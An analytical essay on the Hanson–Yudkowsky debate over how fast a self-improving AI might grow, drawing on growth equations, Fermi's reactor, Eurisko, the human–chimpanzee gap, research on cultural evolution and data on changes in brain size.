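Yudkowsky illustrates the effect of feedback with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, she has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. Her total depends only on how much time has passed, which he writes as y = f(t). If she uses each payment to buy more bonds, her later payments increase, so the rate at which her total grows depends on the total itself, or dy/dt = f(y).

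Suppose the bond cost $100, so it pays 10%. After ten years, an owner who spends the interest has received $100, while one who reinvests it once a year has gained about $159. After thirty years, the figures are $300 and about $1,645. The equation for the second owner is dy/dt = my, where m is the interest rate, whose solution is an exponential curve.

Humans have often reinvested their gains, but never in redesigning the brain. Yudkowsky argues that a self-improving AI would use its gains to redesign its own mind. This is why he rejected Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles within weeks. He thought that if the next big invention were a series of drugs worth five IQ points each, the economy might double every seven years, and that if it were an AI rewriting its own code, the economy could double in far less than a month. Hanson answered that his estimate was an average over the things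 that might come next, and that he had never claimed they would all have the same effect.

Yudkowsky predicted that a self-improving AI would either "flatline" or explode. He argued that it would improve at a pace that seemed moderate to humans only if its returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

Feedback alone doesn't imply this, because the shape of the growth depends on the function f. If dy/dt = y, growth is exponential, as with the bond. If dy/dt = y², the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, as in Kremer's model. If dy/dt = 1/y, an AI would keep improving itself for as long as it ran, but more and more slowly. Yudkowsky could answer that most such curves would still look either flat or explosive on a human timescale, but that answer depends on how fast an AI would work as well as on feedback.

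Yudkowsky expects an explosive f because of how brains evolved. Suppose constant pressure from natural selection improved brains at a constant rate, so that ability is proportional to the total effort spent improving it. If an AI supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its ability, the equation becomes dy/dt = my and growth is exponential. If effort became more productive as brains improved, growth is faster than exponential. If each equal gain had required ten times as much effort as the last, the AI's progress would soon become very slow. Yudkowsky believes the record of human evolution rules out this third possibility. But constant returns give only a steady doubling time, and this calculation doesn't determine whether it would be a day or a decade.

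Yudkowsky did not think anyone could solve equations like these to describe a real self-improving AI. He used them only to show why he did not expect past trends to continue.

### The multiplication factor

The same post about cascades describes the first nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of them split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new splits that each split causes. On 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, the physicist Enrico Fermi had a 57-layer pile of uranium and graphite, with control rods that absorbed neutrons. His team drew the last rod out in stages, and each time the neutron count rose and levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down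 twenty-eight minutes later.

At that point k was 1.0006. If it had been 0.9994, each split would have led to a chain of about 1,700 splits on average before the reaction died out, since the total is 1/(1 − k). With k above 1, the reaction keeps growing, so a tiny change in the pile can determine whether the reaction dies out or grows.

Yudkowsky uses k loosely for the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. One of his examples is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Suppose the compiler makes itself 20% faster and uses the saved time to look for more improvements. On his simplified assumptions, k is 0.2, so the total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never exceeds 25%.

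Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, was a more ambitious attempt. It worked by rules of thumb, and it could revise those rules, including the rules for revising rules. For example, it changed a rule to investigate extreme cases into one to investigate cases close to the extremes. It designed fleets that won a championship in the war game Traveller, with Lenat helping to weed out bad rules. Eventually its improvements stopped leading to enough further improvements, and Lenat couldn't get it any further. Yudkowsky thought it stalled because it lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets a person solve a whole class of problems at once.

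Yudkowsky also thinks the computer mouse has too small a k. In the comments on *Recursion, Magic*, the post that discusses Eurisko, he explained that only "reinvestable improvement" counts, meaning improvement that goes into making better tools for making tools, so faster office work doesn't qualify. Programmers use programming languages to write better ones, but he doubted that computer science would be far behind where it was if nobody had invented the mouse.

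Yudkowsky called the comparison between the reactor and AI inexact. Discoveries differ from one another far more than neutrons do, and an AI can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He therefore didn't expect an AI to grow along a smooth curve that anyone could calculate in advance. He had earlier described his comparisons with evolution as "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

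A commenter on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* objected that Hanson would accept everything the Fermi story proves. This seems right, since Hanson agrees that growth can feed on itself and has changed speed abruptly in the past. The reactor shows that a small change in k can have a large effect, but we can't infer from it whether k would be above 1 inside a single AI project or only across the whole economy.

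### Hanson's test

In June 2008 Hanson tried to derive testable predictions from Yudkowsky's theory. Yudkowsky had written that a few small changes, such as sex and science, alter the process of optimization itself, after which "everything proceeds faster". Hanson took this to mean that the greatest accelerations should come with a new kind of optimizer, such as natural selection or human brains with culture. Smaller ones should come with improvements to an existing optimizer, such as cells and sex in biology or writing and science among humans, and ordinary discoveries should matter least.

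Hanson found little sign of this in the record. One list of dramatic events in the fossil record runs from the first cells, 3.8 billion years ago, to the first many-celled animals, 0.6 billion years ago. He thought that perhaps two of its five events were improvements to natural selection and that none was a new optimizer, but he didn't press the point because the fossil record is poor. He had better data for the last three transitions, which were the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Growth had sped up by similar factors at each, whereas Yudkowsky's ranking made the arrival of humans by far the greatest. It also seemed to Hanson that writing hadn't caused farming and that a scientific way of thinking hadn't caused industry.

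The test works best on farming and industry, where Hanson had reasonable data and a rival explanation. It is much weaker on the arrival of humans, the transition most like the one Yudkowsky expects from AI. Hanson said he didn't know enough about the first humans to comment, and his figure for that speed-up depends on the rough comparison with animal brains.

Yudkowsky protested that Hanson was overinterpreting him. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect a future change to the thinking process to cause an acceleration if such changes did not cause the past ones.

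Yudkowsky gave his full answer in November, saying he had never meant that an innovation's effect depends only on how deeply it changes the search. The speed of a search depends on how many good options lie nearby, how many resources go into looking, and how well the searcher uses them. An ordinary discovery can have a huge effect by opening up new options, as the specialisation of cells did for animals. Deep changes are rare in the record of life because evolution can't plan ahead. A change that would speed up evolution over a thousand generations still dies out unless it helps within the next few. So most of history consists of ordinary discoveries leading to others, and he argues that a process that also improves the searcher should go faster still. Hanson agreed that deeper innovations are probably bigger on average, but said that many other things affect their size too.

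This answers Hanson's question, but the theory has three adjustable quantities, none of which anyone has measured, so it can fit almost any pattern of growth. The history of farming and industry therefore no longer counts against Yudkowsky, but it barely supports him either.

His other reply was that population and output are bad measures of the search for ideas. For example, a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better may replace the old kind, but if the supply of prey is fixed, the land will support fewer wolves, so the population will fall even though the design has improved. The same can happen with human inventions. Better weapons don't increase the number of people the land can feed, and in a very competitive industry a cheaper way of making something may benefit customers without raising profits.

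In 1966, the evolutionary biologist George Williams questioned the usual measures of evolutionary progress, including complexity. The "lowly" liver fluke takes several body forms as it moves through water, snails and sheep, and its life cycle is more complicated than a frog's. Yudkowsky would rather measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones. He expected sexual reproduction to have raised that speed, but thought it would be hard to predict from this what fossils should show.

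Yudkowsky is right that counting people or goods can miss an improvement in the search for ideas. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had no grounds for confidence unless he could connect his abstractions to the historical record or to some other data. Yudkowsky said that how closely he had to fit the data depended on what he was trying to predict. He would need a close fit to forecast a doubling time, but a much looser one to say whether there should be rabbit fossils from the Precambrian, long before any mammals. He thought that whether AI would take off smoothly was one of the easy questions.

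Hanson has the stronger argument here. Most biologists could answer the question about rabbits without knowing any growth rates, but whether a takeoff is smooth depends on the shape of the growth curve. Yudkowsky's later argument that a smooth takeoff is unlikely also relies on the observed path of human progress. If output is too poor a measure for Hanson to test the theory with, it can't give Yudkowsky much support either.

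### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013) returned to the problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for MIRI. He asks how much additional thinking ability a mind gains when it works to improve itself, for example by buying more computers, running faster or improving its own methods. He sets out three possible answers in terms of k.

If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". For example, suppose an AI's improvement is only the natural logarithm of the work it puts in. A thousand units of work then produce about seven units of improvement, and adding those seven to the next thousand units of work raises the result by less than a hundredth of a unit. If k is slightly above 1, the result is a "combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the world economy but no single system contributes much of the total. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson,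 but notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. If k is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest quickly, the result is an explosion.

The speed of reinvestment matters as much as k. In Fermi's pile, about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and the chain reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. By analogy, an AI that has to wait for someone to build a new chip factory will grow slowly, even if the factory eventually yields a large return. Yudkowsky therefore expects an explosion to come from rewriting code and taking over computers that already exist.

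He acknowledges that his evidence on returns is mixed. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power to look ahead a few more moves. But by his figures, better software let Deep Rybka 3 reach a rating about 500 points above that of IBM's Deep Blue with roughly a fifth of the computing power. Intel's research spending grew exponentially, and the speed of its chips grew even faster. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. In a footnote, he says he suspects that, in many fields, exponentially growing investment in science produces a roughly constant amount of progress each year. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier account of knowledge building on itself exponentially, though he blames the lack of acceleration partly on how science is organised.

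Yudkowsky doesn't think picking a curve from this list can settle the matter. His main argument against extrapolating Hanson's curves comes from the economist Robert Lucas. For years, American unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high. When the Federal Reserve tried to lower unemployment by tolerating inflation, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the old relationship changed. Lucas concluded that a pattern may hold only under the conditions that produced it, so forecasters should look for its causes. Yudkowsky thinks Hanson's growth curves likewise depend on the fact that no one could improve the human brain.

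To illustrate this, he takes the observation that computing power doubles every eighteen months. If the researchers were programs running on the new computers, they would work twice as fast after the first doubling. The next doubling would take nine months and the one after that four and a half, so computing power would reach infinity after three years. He doesn't believe this forecast, but he thinks any sensible account of how people build chips should predict some acceleration. The argument weakens Hanson's extrapolation but doesn't provide another number to replace it, since Lucas's point implies only that a pattern may break, not which way or how far.

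Yudkowsky also thinks Hanson's model of an economy of brain emulations focuses on the least valuable investment, which is adding more minds of the same quality. He expects larger or faster minds to be worth more than extra ones, and better-designed minds to be worth the most. When he complained that the model left these out, Hanson replied that he could leave out a factor without thinking it negligible, and that every model has to leave out something important.

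Yudkowsky raises one serious difficulty for his own side. Humans may owe much of their success to a single step that can't be repeated, gaining the ability to pass on what they learn. The more of the gain came from speech and writing, the less came from better brains, and the less reason there is to expect a similar gain from improving minds further. He replies that humans have probably not crossed every such threshold, since they can't copy their skills directly into one another or edit their own brains. That is plausible, but he concedes that growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains.

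He also concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave a lot of room for error. This was much of Hanson's complaint in 2008, and the paper's proposed remedy partly addresses it. According to MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013), the next step would be for each side to write down its curves for returns on investment, so that it could say which possibilities history had already ruled out. Yudkowsky left the curves as an open problem.

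## Why did humans leave chimpanzees behind?

Human brains have barely changed since the last ice age, so growth since then can't directly show what a better brain adds. Human and chimpanzee brains do differ. The two lineages separated perhaps six or seven million years ago, and there are now billions of humans but only a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees. Yudkowsky thinks the rise of human intelligence is a better guide to AI than the rise of farming or industry, while Hanson thinks culture explains why humans got so far ahead of chimpanzees.

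The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is far from a controlled experiment. Humans also ended up with free hands, longer childhoods, wider social networks and language. No other lineage has developed the same way, so we can't check which of these were necessary. Yudkowsky admitted at Jane Street that nearly everyone in this argument was reasoning from one sample.

### Small changes to an ape's brain

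A human brain has a volume of about 1,300 cubic centimetres, a little more than three times a chimpanzee's 400. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky puts the ratio at around four, but he doesn't think size explains much. Australopithecus was an upright ape whose brain was not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so Yudkowsky argues that if a larger brain had been enough to turn Australopithecus into a human, the change would probably have taken much less time than it did. He concludes that most of the difference lies in the brain's algorithms.

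In his debate with Hanson at Jane Street (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky), Yudkowsky argued that human brains had changed little since the split from chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have almost exactly the same brain areas as humans, though some are larger in humans, and he thought five million years was too short for evolution to build much complex new machinery. He called human intelligence "the last layer of icing on the cake". Yet chimpanzees take no part in the human economy. They have knowledge of their own, such as how to catch ants by pushing a branch into an anthill, but Yudkowsky pointed out that there is no branch of science in which they do better than people because they know more about it.

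In *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, a LessWrong post, he also said that a human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, "but four chimps cannot compete with one human". He inferred that enlarging a brain does far more than adding a second brain and letting the two talk. But chimpanzees can't talk, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a larger brain from the benefit of language.

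Brain size may also matter more than Yudkowsky allows. In 2012 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, since its 86 billion neurons are about as many as one would expect in a primate brain that large. A cell count would miss changes in wiring, so this doesn't refute Yudkowsky, but it makes it harder to assume that the human brain has a special design.

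Yudkowsky looked for diminishing returns in the fossil record and found no sign of them. Australopithecus appeared about four million years ago, Homo erectus about two million years ago and Homo sapiens about 300,000 years ago. If the step from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens had been ten times as hard as the step from Australopithecus to Homo erectus, it should have taken around twenty million years instead of less than two. He concedes that this is hard to quantify, and he thinks selection for intelligence was probably growing stronger over the period, which could hide some increase in difficulty.

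His other evidence concerns energy. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's supply, which could otherwise go to the immune system or to muscle. Natural selection tends towards a balance in which an extra unit of energy does about as much for survival and reproduction wherever the body uses it. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with less energy, and further thinking did little for survival and reproduction, the brain should shrink, because the energy saved would do more good elsewhere. Hominid brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable.

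This is a good argument that returns to intelligence were not falling steeply, but it leaves open what the extra intelligence was for. A larger brain would also have become more valuable if each generation had more to learn from its elders.

### A missing gear or a flight of stairs

In "Surprised by Brains", a dialogue from November 2008, Yudkowsky imagined two observers who have watched life on Earth but have never seen intelligence. They argue about whether the new hominids will become important. The skeptic argues that chimpanzees should be 95% as good at trading ideas, because they share 95% of the hominids' genome and most of the selection that shaped hominid brains shaped theirs too. The skeptic adds that even if chimpanzees are worse at everything, comparative advantage implies that both species could gain from trade.

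The believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would cost more than the chimpanzee could give in return. Asked why a few million years should make such a difference, the believer has only guesses:

- Learning may earn something like compound interest during childhood.
- A slightly better capacity for abstraction may let a mind skip far more of the options it would otherwise have to try.
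- A brain may become powerful enough to control its own thinking.
- Thought may have a threshold, so that one missing gear makes the difference between walking and flying.
- The hominids may have started on a long run of genetic changes that chimpanzees never began.

The believer adds that all of these may be true and may multiply one another.

The next day Yudkowsky leaned towards the last guess. Apes already had to predict what other apes would do. He suggested that in hominids this skill led to better models of oneself, then language, then politics, which rewarded outwitting rivals, and then a preference for witty mates. "We fell up the stairs," he wrote. He called this guess unoriginal and said it was hard to tell from fossils what happened in what order.

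By 2011, Yudkowsky was using a different analogy. Someone who dials 90% of his phone number correctly doesn't reach 90% of him. In the same way, he said, 90% of a human is not 90% of a scientist. He called this the "one wrong number" curve.

If chimpanzees lack one digit, a single discovery could take an AI project from useless to formidable. If they lack a whole flight of stairs, a project might need many discoveries, and its rivals could make some of them first. In 2008 Yudkowsky attributed the gap to "a whole bag of design improvements", but at Jane Street he told Hanson that an AI project might need only one or two architectural insights. Human evolution supports the first claim more than the second. Hanson asked how many more differences like the one between chimpanzees and humans remained to be found.

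### Hanson's threshold

After the debate Hanson wrote that "the key human advantage was accumulating insights via culture". Chimpanzees have culture too, since neighbouring communities use different tools and techniques, but in his view they don't have enough of it. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on. Free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it, presumably because they could carry tools through varied environments and so apply more kinds of knowledge.

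Hanson thinks culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and then takes off. To see roughly how that could happen, suppose each generation keeps half of what it could learn from the last. After five generations, about 3% of a new technique is left, leaving little to build on. If each generation keeps 99%, about 95% is left. A modest improvement in copying could therefore let one species accumulate discoveries while another keeps losing them, even if individuals of both species are about equally inventive.

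Hanson thought humans took nearly all the gains because chimpanzees could neither copy humans nor trade with them. In a comment on "Surprised by Brains", he added that useful genes rarely cross between species, so genes that improved human brains could spread only as humans did. Yudkowsky replied that people would likewise be unable to adopt an AI's improved way of thinking in their own brains. Hanson was more interested in whether other AIs could adopt it.

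Hanson's account still requires a change in the brain, because a human child raised in a talkative family learns to talk and a chimpanzee doesn't. Hanson said at Jane Street that nobody knows how much of what sets humans apart came from brain architecture. He claims that such a change mattered because it made culture possible, and that a species can gain culture only once.

### Would a tame chimpanzee make a scientist?

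Yudkowsky asked Hanson why nobody could raise chimpanzees to be scientists. Hanson replied that most animals can't be raised to be anything in human society. People have domesticated only a tiny fraction of species, and he thought the rest mostly refuse orders even when they are clever enough to understand them. He said a chimpanzee might do a job well for a couple of hours and then smash everything some time in the next week, but that if chimpanzees were willing to take orders, "there's a lot of things we could have them do".

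Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists. Hanson replied that many roles, even in laboratories, don't require much intelligence. Yudkowsky then asked whether chimpanzees could be innovators. According to the transcript in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson never claimed that they could. In his written summary, he said only that domestication explains why chimpanzees can't fill society's lowest positions. He pointed out that people with low IQs can't fill the highest positions either, though there is no reason to think such people lack some special piece of architecture.

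That comparison supports his argument less than he suggests. People with low IQs nearly always learn a language, follow explanations and teach others, while a chimpanzee raised among people does these things barely or not at all. Temperament matters for learning from humans. In 2002 Brian Hare and colleagues reported that dogs were better than chimpanzees at using a person's pointing or gaze to find hidden food, although dogs have much smaller brains. But dogs have not accumulated knowledge despite thousands of years of domestication, so docility isn't enough.

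Yudkowsky's example was Kanzi, who he said was probably the world's smartest chimpanzee but did not become a scientist. Kanzi was actually a bonobo, a species as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are. As an infant, he learned to use a keyboard of symbols while researchers were trying to teach it to his adoptive mother. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (1993) later gave him 660 spoken requests, many of them too odd for him to have learned the responses by rote. He carried out 72% correctly, against 66% for a two-year-old girl. He also learned to strike sharp flakes from stone. Growing up among people evidently brought out abilities that wild bonobos don't show. But Kanzi lived to 44 without advancing far beyond what a small child can do with language.

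In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a seven-month-old chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their ten-month-old son, Donald. At first Gua did better than Donald on several tests, including obeying simple requests, but she never learned to speak, and Donald began copying her food calls. The Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months. One pair of infants can't prove much, but Donald's readiness to imitate is consistent with later, larger studies.

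### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as copying a solution they had been shown or working out what someone was trying to do.

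| | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | about a third |
| Orangutans | about 59% | about a third |

Chimpanzees did better than the children on the tool-use task. The widest gap was in social learning, where most children copied the solution and most apes did not. Herrmann and her co-authors concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, and that these skills develop before any general advantage in reasoning.

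This fits Hanson's view well, but the test had weaknesses. Frans de Waal, Christophe Boesch and colleagues objected in 2008 that the apes had to learn from and communicate with a different species, while the children faced an adult human with a parent nearby. The results also depend on age. Victoria Wobber and colleagues (2014) tested children and apes between the ages of two and four and found similar physical skills at two, but by four the children had moved ahead. The children may have been learning from adults, or their brains may have been maturing differently, and the tests can't separate these explanations.

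Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) tested whether groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and three- and four-year-old children could build on their own successes. Their puzzle box had three stages, with each solution building on the previous one and earning a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and four others had reached the second. No capuchin reached the third stage in 53 hours. The children had only two and a half hours, but in five of their eight groups at least two children reached the third stage.

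The children also explained the box to each other, imitated each other's actions and gave away some of the stickers they won, and those who received more of this help got further. The researchers saw no such teaching or sharing among the apes and monkeys, and they found little evidence that bullying or stealing had held the chimpanzees back. The study is good evidence that teaching and imitation help a group build on what it knows. It doesn't explain why children teach, but part of the reason is presumably that their brains can represent what someone else doesn't know.

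### Do chimpanzees have cumulative culture?

Many researchers had thought that apes could copy only what they might have worked out alone, an idea that Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello set out in 2009. If it were right, ape culture could make a behaviour more or less common, but could never produce one that a single clever ape couldn't invent.

Two experiments published in 2024 challenged the idea that only humans can learn from others what they fail to work out alone. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a machine that dispensed peanuts if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, held a drawer open, put the ball in and closed the drawer. In three months none of them managed it. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, and over the next three months fourteen others learned the skill. Alice Bridges and colleagues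 found something similar in bumblebees. No bee working alone solved a two-step puzzle in up to 24 days, but five of fifteen learned to solve it after watching a trained bee.

In both cases, humans supplied the original solution, and the animals copied it without improving it. The experiments therefore show that these animals can learn something they were unlikely to invent. Cumulative culture requires this ability, but it also requires a long series of improvements.

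There is some evidence that wild chimpanzees build on earlier techniques. Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues (2024) combined genetic evidence of past migration with records of foraging behaviour from 35 chimpanzee study sites. The most complex techniques, in which a chimpanzee uses several tools in sequence, tended to occur in populations linked by migration. Young females usually move between communities, so they may have carried techniques with them. This pattern resembles the effect of contact between groups on human technology, but it is a correlation, and nobody watched the techniques develop.

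Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in the same year that cumulative culture is not unique to humans, and that human culture stands out because it is open-ended. A whale song or a termite-fishing method can improve for a while and then stop improving, whereas people keep finding new things to combine. If they are right, Hanson's threshold can't simply be the point when knowledge begins to accumulate. Chimpanzees may have passed that point and stopped soon afterwards, so we would still need to explain what keeps human culture going.

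### Working it out or learning it from others

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, gives most of the credit to reasoning. In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), he develops an idea from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Plants and animals evolve defences such as poison, speed and thick shells, and can improve them only over many generations. Humans can get around these defences within one lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect. A hunter can infer from tracks where an antelope is heading and how tired it is. Pinker argues that this ability evolved together with language and cooperation, because people who work out how to do things have useful knowledge to talk about, and cooperating gives them a reason to share it.

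Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich replied the next year in *The Cultural Niche* that no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in most of the places where people live. In one of their cases, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older members of an isolated Inuit group in northwest Greenland, and the group lost the ability to make kayaks, fish spears and bows. The survivors had human brains, had seen the tools in use and badly needed them, yet went without them for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived and retaught them the skills.

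In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich describes how the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills were stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a fern that can destroy vitamin B1 unless it is prepared properly. Burke and Wills ate plenty of it without following the whole method, and they weakened and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

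People can improve a technique without understanding it. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) asked chains of five people to make a wheel roll faster down a track by moving four weights along its spokes. Each person saw the previous person's last attempts. The wheels got faster along the chains, but participants' understanding of what made them faster did not improve. Under Pinker's theory, we would expect speed and understanding to improve together.

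But the wheel had only four weights to move, so people could improve it a lot by trial and error. Trial and error could not have produced a vaccine or a nuclear reactor. The Inuit and Australian cases show that intelligence can fail without inherited knowledge, which Pinker can accept, but they don't show that the people who first worked out how to build kayaks or prepare nardoo, perhaps a small piece at a time, did so without much reasoning. The cultural account seems right about how most people get most of their skills, but it leaves open how much people's intelligence affects the rate at which those skills improve.

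### Brains that evolved for culture

Henrich thinks brains and culture each changed the other, a process known as gene–culture coevolution. In the standard small example, genes that let adults digest milk sugar spread through several herding populations after people began keeping dairy animals. Cooking may have had a larger effect, because softer and more digestible food lets an animal manage with smaller teeth and a shorter gut, which leaves more energy for the brain.

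In Henrich's account, useful know-how gave an advantage to children who were better at learning from others. Their larger brains could then maintain more know-how, which increased the advantage further. It is hard to explain how this process could begin. A large brain needs a lot of energy and brings little benefit when nobody nearby knows much worth learning, but a species with small brains can't build up much knowledge.

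Henrich suggests that living on the ground got hominids past this obstacle. It freed their hands, left discarded tools where others could find them and made it easier to watch one another. Predators forced them into larger groups. In such groups, he thinks, more males formed lasting bonds with females, so children had more recognised relatives to feed them through a long childhood and more people to learn from. This account is speculative, as Henrich acknowledges. A computer model he built with Michael Muthukrishna and others (2018) produces runaway growth in brain size and knowledge only under a narrow range of conditions, which would help explain why it has happened only once.

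The timing is a problem for the simplest version of the cultural explanation. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make stone tools from the last 3.3 million years. Until about 600,000 years ago, the tools were not clearly more complicated than those that people or apes might make without an accumulated tradition. By then hominid brains were already more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. Either larger brains came well before much cumulative culture, as Yudkowsky might expect, or the earlier culture left no trace because it consisted of things like knowledge of plants or skill with wood.

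If Henrich is broadly right, no one can say how much of human power comes from architecture and how much from content. The ability to learn from others is architecture, but it evolved because there was content to learn. Human power depends on both, since a person without culture would starve in most places and a chimpanzee couldn't learn from a library. Henrich's account also weakens Yudkowsky's use of brain growth as evidence against Hanson, because the feedback loop between culture and brains would also explain the rising returns.

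Hanson and Yudkowsky can still disagree about what further improvement would do. In LessWrong discussions in 2021, a commenter who largely accepted Henrich's model described culture as a jump from zero to one. A species that can accumulate knowledge will leave behind one that can't, but accumulating it slightly faster need not have the same effect. By this reasoning, a slightly superhuman AI would be an important participant in the human economy rather than found a separate civilization. A much better learner might still leave humans behind, particularly if it can start from what people have already written down.

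### What was evolution selecting for?

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is little evidence about AI, though he accepted that humans are vastly better at technology with brains only about three times as large. Chimpanzees evolved to find food, mate and deal with other chimpanzees, he argued. Nothing was pushing them steadily towards science, so it isn't surprising if fairly simple changes would make them much better at it. If natural selection had been working mainly to make chimpanzees good at technology, he wrote, the human case would suggest that three times the computing power and a little adjustment can transform what a mind can do.

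Christiano thought humans are also better than chimpanzees at the things chimpanzees did evolve to do, but that the difference is much smaller. He compared evolution with ordinary technology. Engineers usually improve the features they care about in small steps, because they have already made the large, easy improvements. Features that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly as a side effect of something else. Developers will be trying to make AI useful, so he expected its usefulness to rise fairly continuously.

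Christiano argued that a species can go a long time with hardly any selection for culture and then, when circumstances change, come under strong selection for it. One objection is that natural selection always favours reproductive success, and humans have had plenty of that. He answered that selection can't favour a skill because it will matter to an animal's distant descendants, and that it works mostly through advantages to individuals, who gain little from adding to what later generations know. He didn't expect the whole field of AI to change its aim in a comparable way, though he acknowledged that such a change can happen while a single system is being trained.

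Yudkowsky replied in 2021, in a published discussion of the essay. He thought chimpanzees were useless for technology because their minds are not general enough. Building the first nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else, and no animal could have evolved a separate skill for each. Humans evolved to chip hand axes and outwit each other, and the same brains could also handle all of these subjects. He agreed that generality might develop differently if people were aiming for it. But he saw no reason to be confident that an AI with human depth of thought would be preceded by one with nearly as much depth and only a tenth of the practical effect.

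Christiano had also argued that before anyone can train a very powerful AI, someone else can train a slightly worse one. Yudkowsky answered that evolution, too, had first produced a slightly worse human, Homo erectus. Homo erectus made similar hand axes for more than a million years, so a predecessor can be close in design and still give little warning of what comes next.

A commenter imitating Yudkowsky tried to quantify the warning. Homo erectus appeared about two million years ago and life about 3.77 billion years ago. The same fraction of the 65 years since AI research began is between twelve and thirteen days. Yudkowsky called it a pretty good imitation, but the figure depends on the starting date. Counting from the first animal brains, about 600 million years ago, gives about eleven weeks. Both calculations rest on the assumption that AI research moves through the stages of intelligence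 in the same proportions as evolution did, so neither answers Christiano's objection.

Christiano makes the stronger argument about what the chimpanzee case can prove. If his explanation of the human jump is even fairly likely, the jump is weak evidence that intelligence itself advances in sudden steps. But his forecast of gradual progress also depends on developers being able to measure and improve the abilities that matter most. If they train a system for one purpose and general reasoning emerges as a by-product, their situation will be more like evolution's than he expected.

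## What can growth with unchanged brains prove?

Hanson and Yudkowsky both treat the human brain as constant during the Holocene, the 11,700 years since the last ice age. Anthropologists and geneticists have since tested this assumption and found it only roughly true. Skulls may have become smaller, and genetic variants associated with higher intelligence test scores became more common in at least one part of the world. Neither change is nearly large enough to explain the growth in human power. But even if the brain had not changed at all, that wouldn't show that a better brain would add little to human power.

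### Did brains shrink?

DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, compiled the braincase volumes of 985 apes, early humans and modern people from the last ten million years, and looked for dates when the trend changed. They found that brains began growing quickly about 2.1 million years ago, grew more slowly from about 1.5 million years ago, and started to shrink only about 3,000 years ago. Their estimated rate of shrinkage implies a loss of about 11% since then. They suggested that people could manage with smaller brains because they increasingly stored knowledge outside their own heads and made decisions in groups. This explanation, if correct, would fit Hanson's view very well.

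In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the same data and found no decrease. More than half of the specimens came from the most recent hundred years, and only 23 came from the critical period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. The recent group also included 165 skulls of Australian hunter-gatherers, who had not made the transition to farming that was supposed to explain the decrease. When Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the modern human skulls within each century, so that the many recent skulls no longer dominated, the turning point disappeared. They concluded that human brain size had been "remarkably stable" for 300,000 years.

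The original team replied that averaging by century lets a single odd skull from a poorly sampled century count as much as hundreds from a well-sampled one. In *Human brains have shrunk* (2023), DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues removed some of the disputed skulls, added others and compared the two periods directly. Average brain volume was 1,458 cubic centimetres in modern humans from before the Holocene and about 1,330 in recent people worldwide, weighted by continental population. They estimated the overall decrease at 100 to 150 cubic centimetres, or roughly one standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals typically differ from the average). They also cited studies going back to 1934 that had found a decrease in many parts of the world.

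A modest decrease in brain size seems likely because many collections of skulls show it, but its date is much less certain. Comparing two averages can't show when the change happened, and the ancient skulls that survive are not a random sample of ancient people. Smaller bodies explain only part of the decrease. DeSilva and Traniello's team cite an estimate that the Holocene decrease in body size would account for about 22 cubic centimetres of it.

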